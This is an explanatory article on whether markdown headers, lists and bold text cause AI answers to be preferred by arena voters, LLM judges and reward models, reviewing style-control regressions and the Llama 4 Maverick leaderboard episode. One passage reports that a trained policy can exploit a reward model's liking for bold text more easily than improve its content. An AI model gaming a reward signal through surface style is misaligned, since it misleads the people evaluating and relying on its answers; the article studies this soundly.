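# Do Markdown Headers, Bullet Lists and Bold Text Cause AI Answers to Be Preferred?

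## Formatted answers, the judges who compare them, and the problem of cause

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs) and often format their answers with headers, bullet lists and bold text. Developers and researchers evaluate these models largely by having a person or another AI model compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Answers with more formatting tend to win, but they also tend to differ from the losing answers in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the formatting itself. This matters because developers use such comparisons to rank models and to train new ones.

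Suppose someone asks how to keep fresh basil from wilting. One answer might be a short paragraph:

You can keep basil like cut flowers, by trimming the stems, standing it in a glass of water and changing the water every two days. It keeps better on the counter, because the cold of a fridge turns the leaves black.

Another might give the same advice like this:

```
### Keeping basil fresh

- **Trim the stems** and stand the basil in a glass of water, as you would cut flowers.
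- **Keep it on the counter**, because the cold of a fridge turns the leaves black.
- **Change the water** every two days.
```

The hash signs, hyphens and asterisks are markdown, a way of formatting plain text that John Gruber published in 2004 with a small program that converts it to HTML, the language of web pages. According to his syntax guide, *Markdown*, he chose punctuation marks that look like what they mean so that people could read a document comfortably without converting it. In *Yours Truly on The Vergecast*, Gruber (2026) linked a jump in markdown's popularity to its spread through LLM systems. A program can count markdown elements, such as headers, bold phrases and list items, by searching for the symbols, which makes formatting much easier to measure than the quality of an answer.

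People usually don't see the Markdown symbols because most chat pages convert them to formatted text first, a step developers call rendering. Gradio's *Chatbot*, a ready-made chat window for web pages, renders bold, italics, code and tables. A person who asked about basil would see a large heading, three round bullets and some bold text. An LLM comparing the two answers normally receives the text as typed, asterisks included. So even when a person and a model both pick the formatted answer, they may be responding to different things.

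### Who does the comparing

Three kinds of judge make these comparisons: human voters, LLM judges and reward models.

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in 2023. Its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), presents it as a platform for evaluating models by crowdsourced preferences. A visitor types a question, and the site shows answers from two models side by side. The visitor can vote straight away or continue the conversation first, and may choose either answer, call a tie or reject both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can base a vote on a model's reputation. The French government runs a similar arena, Compar:IA. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui,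 2025) reports that visitors to Chatbot Arena had cast more than 4.2 million votes by October 2025, but cautions that the site attracts researchers, engineers and early adopters, whose tastes may not match those of the general public.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to say which of two answers is better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes one set-up, in which the judge receives a question and two answers and returns a verdict of A, B or tie, with its reasoning. LLM judges have become a common substitute for human evaluation, which is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test, OpenAI's GPT-4 compares each new model's answers to 805 prompts with answers GPT-4 wrote.

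A reward model takes a question and a single answer and produces a score, where a higher score stands for a better answer. Two answers can be compared by subtracting one score from the other. Most reward models are LLMs that developers have adapted for scoring.

Developers build reward models mainly to train other models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already follow instructions and collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the answer that a paid worker, a user or an LLM judge preferred. They train the reward model on these pairs until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. The model they want to improve, called the policy, then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods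 skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference data.

This process falls short of what developers want in at least two ways. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preferred answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Developers would also like to match the preferences of all their users, but they usually have labels from a fairly small group of people. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward model as a proxy for this reason. If the preferred answers in the data happen to contain more bold text, the reward model may give bold text a high score regardless of content. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can exploit this more easily than it can improve the content of its answers.

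### From votes to ratings

A single vote says little about which of two models is better overall, since a weak model sometimes beats a strong one. Arenas therefore combine many votes with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength rating:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(rating A − rating B)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two models have equal ratings, the difference is zero and each has a 50% chance of winning. A computer finds the ratings by searching for the values that make the actual votes most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, because adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction.

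Most arenas report ratings on a stretched scale, where a gap between two models corresponds to odds. Odds are wins divided by losses, whereas a win rate is wins divided by all comparisons. A model that wins 75 comparisons out of 100 has a win rate of 75% and odds of 3. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) explain in *What Wins a Vote?* that a gap of 400 points on the usual scale means odds of 10. A gap of 100 points therefore gives odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, which is a win rate of 64%. In the units of the formula, 100 points is a difference of about 0.58, and sigmoid(0.58) gives the same win rate, 0.64.

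Studies of formatting often report their findings as a percentage change in odds, which is easy to mistake for a change in win rate. If a feature raises the odds of winning by 10%, an evenly matched model's odds go from 1 to 1.1, and its win rate rises from 50% to 52.4%, not 60%.

Training for many reward models uses the same formula, with the scores of two answers in place of the ratings of two models. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the answer the labeller preferred.

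A model's rating reflects everything that wins votes, including accuracy, tone, length and layout. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes two imaginary models. Model A is accurate but terse. Model B is weaker on substance but writes long, detailed answers with attractive markdown. Whichever model rates higher, how much of its rating came from substance and how much from style cannot be determined from the rating alone.

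### The causal question

The causal question is how the vote would change if the formatting changed and the content did not. For the basil answers, the same voters would compare the paragraph with a rival answer and the bulleted version with that same rival. The effect of the formatting is the difference between the two win rates.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give a formal version of this question for reward models. Take an attribute of an answer, such as the presence of formatting. Let Y(1) be an answer with the attribute and Y(0) the same answer without it, identical in every other respect. If X is the question and R is the reward model's score, the effect of the attribute is

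average of [ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

Replacing the score with a vote gives the effect on voters, but ordinary data contain only one of the two versions. A model wrote its basil answer either with bullets or without them, and nobody voted on the other version.

How often formatted answers beat different, unformatted ones can be a badly misleading measure of the effect of formatting. Suppose an arena has two models and its voters ignore formatting. The stronger model wins 70% of the time and formats 80% of its answers, while the weaker model formats 20%. Out of every 100 comparisons, about 64 will have formatting only in the stronger model's answer, and about 4 only in the weaker model's. The formatted answer wins 70% of those 64 and 30% of those 4, or about 46 out of 68. Formatted answers therefore win 68% of the time, even though formatting has no effect on the voters. If the weaker model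 were the heavy formatter, the same voters would seem to dislike formatting.

The skill of the model is a confounder because it affects both the formatting and the vote. Side-by-side voting removes some confounders, since the same voter compares two answers to the same question. It doesn't control for differences between the answers, and formatted answers differ from plain ones in several ways at once.

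Length is the most obvious confounder. Longer answers tend to contain more markdown, as Zilinskas and colleagues note, and a voter may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete. Model identity is another, because models format their answers differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise which of several 2024 models had written a text, and concluded that markdown habits account for a moderate part of the differences between models. Caoui reports that in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini used tables in roughly 30 to 40% of their Arena answers, while Anthropic's models rarely did. Between the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, the average Arena answer also went from about 6 bold phrases to about 18 and roughly doubled in length. Models became more capable over the same period, so when an older model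 is compared with a newer one, the newer one is likely to be more capable and to write longer answers with more formatting.

An answer's content can change along with its layout. Lambert's *RLHF Book Full Text* contains two answers to a question about sleeping better. The plain one is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The formatted one has bold headings, a numbered list and bullets, but it also recommends dim lights before bed, little alcohol, morning light and, for persistent problems, seeing a clinician. Someone may prefer the formatted answer for its extra advice rather than its layout.

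Even the causal question is somewhat imprecise. The header on the basil answer adds three words that the paragraph version lacks, so the content is not quite the same. The effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. Reber and colleagues distinguish the two and see no general reason to expect them to match. For example, removing the numbers from a ten-step recipe could easily hurt more than adding bullets to a two-sentence reply would help.

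### What different studies can show

Regressions on arena votes are realistic because they cover many choices that people made about their own questions. Researchers can also add differences in length and markdown counts to the Bradley–Terry formula, a technique called style control. But a regression can control only for variables that researchers have measured. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and note that it might miss, for example, a step-by-step explanation that could make an answer both longer and better.

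Matched pairs come closer to answering the causal question. Researchers usually make them by editing or rewriting an existing answer to produce a second version meant to differ only in formatting. A judge indifferent to formatting should pick the formatted version in about 50% of pairs, so a consistent departure from 50% is evidence of a formatting preference. The main worry is that rewriting may change more than the formatting, for instance by fixing typos. In a harsher test, researchers format only the worse of two answers to find out how large a difference in quality formatting can outweigh.

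Training experiments can establish whether a preference for formatting passes from the data into a model's answers. Researchers add a known quantity of data in which the formatted answer is always preferred, train a reward model on it, and check how the resulting policy writes. These experiments don't test whether the preference was sensible to begin with.

Many papers call a preference for formatted answers "format bias", but the word "bias" assumes that the preference is mistaken, which needs evidence. A vote for the bulleted basil answer is reasonable if the bold phrases help a cook spot the warning about the fridge, but if the layout only makes the advice look more careful, the voter is rewarding appearance. Studies of reading are relevant here because they test whether people find, understand or remember more when a text has headings, lists or bold type.

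## Chatbot Arena votes and the regression that counts markdown

In August 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many Claude users thought Claude should rank higher. Li and colleagues suspected that writing style was part of the explanation, since voters might choose a long, well-formatted answer over a better one. They introduced style control to measure how much style affected the rankings.

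### How style control works

Style control adds four numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula, each describing one way in which the two answers differ:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(rating A − rating B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold phrases and list items. Length is measured in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Each γ (gamma) is a style coefficient, a weight that is the same for every model. The regression estimates these weights together with the ratings. If the weight for lists is positive, having more list items than its rival raises an answer's predicted chance of winning, whichever model wrote it.

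Twenty extra tokens are a bigger difference between short answers than between long ones, so Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total:

z = (A − B) / (A + B)

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens this gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, 20/60, or about 0.33. They then rescale the four measures to make their coefficients comparable.

Under the same formula, an answer with one header and an answer with twenty both get a difference of 1 against a rival with none. The regression is therefore more informative about having some formatting when the rival has none than about adding more.

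Fitting the ratings and style weights together controls for one confounder, the model's skill. In the imaginary arena where voters ignored formatting, style control would attribute the formatted answers' 68% win rate to the stronger model's rating and give formatting a weight of about zero. The weight depends on whether a model does better than its rating predicts when it formats more than usual relative to its rival.

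### What the 2024 votes showed

LMSYS, the research group that ran the arena at the time, published the coefficients in the original copy of its post *Does style matter?*, on its website. It fitted the regression three times, with different features each time.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
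| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length was by far the strongest feature, and Li and colleagues call the markdown effects "second order". If the rescaling was the usual division by the standard deviation, a measure of how much a feature typically varies, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length would have 28% better odds. That would raise an evenly matched model's win rate from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard's scale. The same lead on lists would raise it to 50.8%, and a lead on lists, headers and bold text together would raise it to just under 52%, or about 13 points.

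The second row shows that a study that ignores length can easily overstate the effect of formatting. Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, a drop of almost three quarters, and lowers the one for bold text by two thirds. The length coefficient barely changes when markdown is added. Most of the apparent advantage of formatted answers in the markdown-only regression is therefore associated with their length.

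Formatting could still have more than a negligible effect in practice. If a model that starts a bulleted list then tends to write more, some of the effect of formatting comes through the extra length, and the regression counts it as length. The smaller coefficients are the better guide to what happens when one of two equally long answers has more markdown, which is closer to the causal question here.

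Li and colleagues also recalculated the leaderboard. The models are now long out of date, but their ranks still show how much the choice of controls could matter.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
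| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models, and both Claude models rose. Li and colleagues also describe a substantial rise for Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. That rise is hard to see in the overall ranking, where the model stayed sixth with both controls while other models that had tied with it no longer shared its rank. On the leaderboard for hard prompts, Llama-3.1-405B rose from fourth to third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

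Markdown seems to matter more in this table than its coefficients would suggest. Controlling for length alone moved GPT-4o-mini down two places, while controlling for markdown alone moved it down five. This is partly because markdown stands in for length when the regression leaves length out, but GPT-4o-mini also dropped from eighth to eleventh when markdown was added to length as a control. A small effect on each vote can still produce a large change in rank. Many models had similar ratings, so a few points could separate several places, and a model that formats heavily has its small advantage in nearly every comparison.

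### Why the regression cannot settle the cause

Li and colleagues did not assign formatting to answers at random, so the analysis is observational. The regression can therefore attribute an effect to the wrong feature when there is a hidden cause, and they give step-by-step explanation, known as chain of thought, as an example of one.

Suppose a user asks a logic puzzle, and one model gives only the solution while the other sets out its reasoning first. The second answer is longer, but also more likely to be correct and easier to check. A voter may choose it for those reasons, but the regression includes length and not reasoning as a variable, so it attributes the vote to length. Numbered steps could inflate the coefficient for lists in the same way.

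The model ratings don't solve this problem because they measure a model's average strength, and the quality of its answers varies from question to question. A model might write a long, organised answer when it can answer a question well and a short one when it can't. The error could also run in the other direction if models pad weak answers with headings.

If the length coefficient is too high because it includes the benefit of good reasoning, style control lowers the leaderboard ratings of models that explain themselves well. A style-controlled rating estimates how a model would do if voters saw answers of equal length and formatting, and it is only as good as the assumption that those features aren't proxies for substance. Li and colleagues hoped to follow up with randomised trials, which later studies of human readers use.

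### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the regression to emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after noticing that newer models were more emotionally expressive. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, then added these ratings and the number of emoji to the four original features.

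| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold | 0.0135 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

The results for length and markdown are close to those of 2024. Length still matters about eight times as much as the strongest markdown feature, though headers have overtaken lists. The coefficient for emoji is slightly below zero, so there is no sign that emoji won votes once tone and the other features were held fixed.

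Tone mattered about as much as markdown, and voters liked enthusiasm. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons, before controlling for other factors. But very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to requests such as "Roast me", where users want harshness.

When Chen and colleagues left length and markdown out of their regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419. Enthusiastic answers therefore seem to be longer or more formatted, and a regression that omits one of these features will attribute some of its effect to the others. The markdown coefficients could be biased in the same way, because no list of features is complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that positive answers may simply be better.

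### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick were among the models that fell when Chen and colleagues applied their controls. The Maverick version had just caused a dispute over what the leaderboard measured.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public, but when they tried the public model, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the arena answers.

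In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April, LMArena, as the arena was then called, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for public review, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and updated its policies. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. AINews reported that the public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

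The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for votes. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". A developer can also tune for votes without knowing what voters like, by testing many variants and publishing the best. The published model will then tend to have whatever style voters favour. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena in the run-up to Llama 4.

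The Llama 4 Maverick case is much weaker evidence about markdown. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers in the released comparisons as longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Length, layout, emoji and tone changed together, and Meta's tuning may have changed the content too. When Chen and colleagues controlled for these features, the model's rank fell, which suggests that style accounted for some of its success. But they controlled for all the features at once, so the fall doesn't show how much was due to headers and bullets. If their average coefficients apply to this model, length probably helped it more than markdown did, and emoji may not have helped at all. Isolating the effect of markdown would require showing voters the same Maverick answers with and without it.

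### Style control becomes the default

Style control started as an optional view and became the default on Arena's main leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. Scale AI and the French government's Compar:IA also use style control in their own arenas.

Arena does not adjust for style on every leaderboard. In August 2025 it switched the search leaderboard, where models answer with the help of web results, back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects in search and needed separate study. So the coefficients from ordinary chat may not show how much people like formatting in other settings.

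Arena has since used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to writing. In May 2026 it began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias.

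LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, describes the arena's style coefficients as fairly stable over time. This is compatible with the rapid growth in length and bold text that Caoui found, because the regression uses only relative differences. If every model tripled its bold phrases, every z value would stay the same. The regression can show whether the more formatted of two answers tends to win, but not whether voters would prefer less formatting from all models.

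Newer votes from outside Arena give a similar but less precise picture. *RSI Arena* collected votes in two stages and fitted the same four features. The length coefficient was 0.169 in the first stage, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, and 0.394 in the second, with an interval from 0.242 to 0.559. Both intervals include Arena's 2024 figure of 0.249. But the first also includes zero, so that stage had too few votes to distinguish even the strongest style feature's effect from zero. Detecting markdown effects a tenth the size of the length effect would take far more votes.

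### The 140,000-vote dataset

Along with its analysis of the 2025 votes, LMArena released a dataset of about 140,000 of them, with the full conversations and counts of tokens and markdown, so that outside researchers could run their own tests. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses the dataset's counts of headings, bullets and bold phrases to measure how alike two models' answers look. Liu (2026) examines how well such counts predict the winner, which is more relevant here.

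Liu kept about 98,000 comparisons and computed the differences between the two answers on 11 features. Five are markdown counts (headers, bold text, bullets, numbered lists and code blocks), and the rest include word count, number of paragraphs, reading difficulty and flattery. A regression on these features alone reached an AUC of 0.656. AUC measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These features predict votes better than chance but leave most of the outcome unexplained.

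Word count was again the strongest predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Bullets had a slightly negative coefficient, whereas lists had a small positive one in both of the arena's own analyses. Differences between the regressions could explain the opposite signs. For example, Liu counted bullets separately from numbered lists and did not fit a rating for each model. At equal length, the effect of bullets is probably small, and its direction is uncertain.

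Because Liu's main regression has no model ratings, its features could reflect the models' skill. Liu tested this on matchups where the two models' overall win rates were within 5 percentage points. In these close matchups, win rates predicted the winner with an AUC of only 0.53, while style still reached 0.585. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraph structure and bullets became relatively more important. Liu concludes that "formatting decides the winner" when two models are evenly matched.

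An AUC of 0.585 is too weak to support that conclusion, since it is not far above chance and reflects all 11 features, including word count. The comparison with win rates is also lopsided, because Liu chose these matchups for their nearly equal win rates, which could hardly have predicted much.

The test makes it less likely that style is only a sign of a stronger model. But two equally strong models will not give equally good answers to every question. If one understands a particular question better, it may also organise its answer better, and a voter who picks that answer may be responding to the understanding. Matching models by strength does not remove this problem, which also arises in Li and colleagues' chain-of-thought example.

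## Votes in the Scale and French government arenas

Arena's voters visit a website to compare models. Two other arenas have applied style control to votes from people in different situations. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, asks for votes in the middle of ordinary chats. The French government's Compar:IA collects votes from a mainly French-speaking public, and its researchers have published separate estimates for each markdown element. In both arenas, answers with more formatting won more often than the models' ratings alone would predict.

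### Voting in the middle of a chat

Scale opened its arena, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. According to Gu's *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (2025), the voters are contributors to Outlier, one of Scale's platforms, who get free access to leading models through a chat app. The app occasionally invites them to compare two answers, and they can always decline. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), voting works much as it does on Arena, except that one of the two answers comes from the model the person was already using, and the chat then continues from the winning answer.

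These votes probably reflect everyday use better than Arena's do, because the voters opened the app to get something done. About 12% of the prompts involve coding, and 4% are reasoning problems. About 60% of the voters made three comparisons or fewer, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the results. The voters still weren't typical of the public, since 89% had at least some college education and their median age was 31.

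Scale's regression corrects for any advantage of the model already in the conversation and controls for differences in answer length, number of markdown elements and loading time. All three had positive coefficients, so voters tended to prefer longer, more formatted and slower answers. Scale AI published the direction of these effects but not the coefficients, so it is impossible to tell whether markdown mattered more or less than on Arena. The markdown count also combines headers, bold text and lists.

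In the report, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures do not control for style, so they also reflect the skill of the models that write longer answers.

### Slower answers did better

The loading-time result is surprising, since people generally dislike waiting. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the French arena, lists slow answers among the things that might put voters off. Scale AI suggests that voters may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign that the model is thinking harder.

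If that is right, loading time works purely as a sign of effort, because a delay adds nothing to an answer and can't help anyone read it. Voters who reward a delay might well reward a careful-looking layout too, whether or not it helps them.

The coefficient could also be positive without voters responding to the wait, and Scale AI mentions unmeasured confounders. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, as it was for length on Arena, because some models take longer to work through a problem and may answer better as a result. This explanation is plausible because Scale AI found that versions of Claude with extended thinking beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, though not consistently on easier ones.

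Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh on the leaderboard. That correction is fair only if voters preferred its answers because of the longer wait.

### Two models that returned plain text

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. SEAL Showdown came close to this because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini often returned unformatted text there.

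The cause seems to have been a default setting. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* explains that, starting with a December 2024 version of o1, its reasoning models avoid markdown in the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends questions to a model. Developers can ask for markdown by adding a set phrase to their instructions, although one developer reported in the forum thread *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting* that the phrase had no effect on the new models at release. Scale did not prompt the models to use markdown, and showed voters the answers as they came back.

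A default setting is a better source of variation than a model's own choice to use bullets because it doesn't depend on how well the model can answer a particular question. In Caoui's figures, both models often used tables on Arena, so their plain text on Scale's arena probably came from how Scale called them rather than from a fixed habit.

Without style control, o3 ranked ninth and o4-mini twelfth among 13 models. Controlling for markdown alone raised o3 to fifth. It also raised o4-mini's score, but not enough to change its rank. Adding controls for length and loading time returned o3 to ninth, because each lowered its score.

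This pattern fits the idea that the two models lost votes because they wrote in plain text, but the rise after style control is weaker evidence than it looks. Once the markdown coefficient is positive, the formula raises the rating of any model that formats less than its rivals, whatever the reason for its low rating. In Compar:IA's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 across 116 models between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating after control, so average formatting almost fully determined the change.

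The only remaining evidence is the low original ranks of o3 and o4-mini, but these models differ from their rivals in much more than formatting. Scale AI calls the missing formatting a potential confounder and planned to analyse it further.

### Bold, headers and lists in the French votes

Compar:IA opened to the public in October 2024. Visitors don't need an account, and schools and universities use the site widely. Its operators collect no information about visitors' age, education or occupation, but Termignon and colleagues expect them to be more interested in AI than the average person.

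Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 AI models, leaving out ties. Some conversations continued after the vote, so they reconstructed what each voter had seen by then and counted only the formatting in that text. They estimated the effect of each formatting feature on its own, then together with the other formatting features, and then with length and seven measures of language, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, added as well. All three analyses include a rating for each AI model.

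The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it is one standard deviation ahead of its rival on the feature. The figure in brackets is the resulting win rate if the two models are otherwise evenly matched.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% (55.9%) | +19.0% (54.3%) | +11.0% (52.6%) |
| Headers | +22.3% (55.0%) | +9.1% (52.2%) | +6.8% (51.6%) |
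| Lists | +16.8% (53.9%) | +6.6% (51.6%) | +1.7% (50.4%) |
| Emoji | +8.8% (52.1%) | +3.5% (50.9%) | +3.3% (50.8%) |
| Code blocks | +4.8% (51.2%) | +0.8% (50.2%) | +2.4% (50.6%) |

Bold text is the strongest formatting feature in every column. Lists look important on their own, but their effect in the full model is too small to distinguish from zero. The full model covers only 127,092 votes because some answers lacked a language measure. The smaller sample does not explain why the effect of bold text drops in the full model, because a model with only formatting features gives bold +20.4% on the same votes.

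These estimates look much larger than Arena's, where a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with about 2% higher odds of winning with length controlled. But the scales differ, because Li and colleagues divided each difference in counts by the total for both answers, while Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference and warn against comparing the numbers directly. The order of the features is easier to compare. When Zilinskas and colleagues added only length to the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient, as it did on Arena. Its coefficient shrank to +8.3% once they added the language measures, some of which overlap with length.

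Variety of vocabulary has the largest positive coefficient in the full model, at +16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, so it hardly depends on an answer's length. A varied vocabulary may mean that an answer is more specific, and specific answers may be better, so the regression still seems to pick up differences in content.

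When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the AI models' ratings from their full statistical model, the estimate for bold rose from +11.0% to +29.1%, because models that use more bold text also tend to win more. An analysis that ignored which model wrote each answer would therefore overstate the effect of bold.

### Why the estimates shrink

The estimates fall from left to right in the table mainly because the features overlap. An answer with many headers usually also has a lot of bold text, and both are more common in long answers.

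Suppose voters cared about headers but not bold text. A regression that included only bold text would still give it a positive coefficient, because answers with more bold text would tend to have more headers. Adding headers to the regression would correct this, but only through comparisons in which the two features don't vary together, such as those where one answer has more bold text but both have the same number of headers. Bold text would bring no advantage in those comparisons, so its coefficient would fall to zero.

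If headers and bold text always appeared in the same proportion, no amount of data could separate their effects. A weight of 0.2 on bold text alone would predict the votes exactly as well as the same weight on headers alone, or split evenly between them. In real answers, the two vary separately often enough to allow an estimate, but how the regression divides credit between them can depend heavily on a fairly small number of unusual comparisons and on the other variables included. When the analysis covers only randomly paired models, the full regression's estimate for headers drops from +6.8% to +5.1%, while its estimate for bold text stays about the same.

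Zilinskas and colleagues therefore advise against reading any figure in the first two columns as a feature's own contribution. In the column for features on their own, each figure includes the effects of everything that comes with the feature. The full model can understate a feature's contribution, because it counts any extra text that formatting prompts as length.

The effect of formatting as a whole is a little easier to estimate than the effect of each element, because the elements' effects don't have to be separated. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all five formatting features would have about 44% better odds of winning in the formatting regression, a win rate of 59%, and about 28% better odds in the full model, a win rate of 56%. This calculation multiplies the five features' odds ratios, which is reasonable because Zilinskas and colleagues found no reliable evidence that pairs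 of features had more effect in combination. Such answers are probably rather rare, though, and the estimate still can't separate the effect of formatting from that of unmeasured differences in content.

### Formatting by task and subject

Formatting should matter more for some requests than for others. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into task types by keyword and estimated the effects within each type. These estimates control for the other formatting features but not for length.

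| Task | Votes | Bold | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7% | −1.0% (unclear) |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1% | −6.1% |
| Code | 9,749 | +28.1% | +13.1% |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1% | +6.4% (unclear) |
| List or table | 2,956 | +7.8% (unclear) | +16.8% |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7% | −4.5% (unclear) |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9% | −1.5% (unclear) |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% (unclear) | +23.2% |
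| Maths | 1,472 | +16.3% (unclear) | +10.3% (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes zero. Bold text increased votes for explanations, the largest group, but had no clear effect on votes for translations. That makes sense, since a translator has little reason to emphasise words that the original doesn't. Code blocks increased votes when people asked for code and reduced them when people asked for a piece of writing, which probably explains why they seem to have no effect in the overall figures.

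Voters therefore don't seem to reward every kind of markup wherever it appears. But the differences between tasks are only suggestive, because the keyword method is untested, about a third of the prompts fitted no category, and with this many estimates some confidence intervals would exclude zero by chance.

The results are more uniform across subjects. The estimated effect of bold text was positive in all 14, from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government. The intervals are wide for subjects with fewer votes, so the ranking of subjects means little, but the consistently positive estimates make it unlikely that one unusual topic produced the overall effect.

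### Single-turn and multi-turn conversations

As on Arena, voters on Compar:IA can continue the conversation before they choose, but about 89% of the votes followed a single turn. In those votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 30.1% better odds of winning, which is a win rate of 56.5% between evenly matched models. In conversations of two or more turns, the advantage was 7.4%, a win rate of 51.8%. These estimates come from the formatting regression, which controls only for other formatting features, but the advantage also fell in the full model, from 15.8% to 3.1%. In the formatting regression, the advantage for headers fell less, from 11.1% to 6.8%, and the effect of lists hardly changed.

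One interpretation is that formatting matters most at first glance, because a voter who has seen each model follow instructions and respond to a correction has better evidence than how the answers look. Termignon and colleagues note that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. Zilinskas and colleagues offer a more charitable hypothesis, that bold text and headers are reading cues, most useful when a voter has little else to go on.

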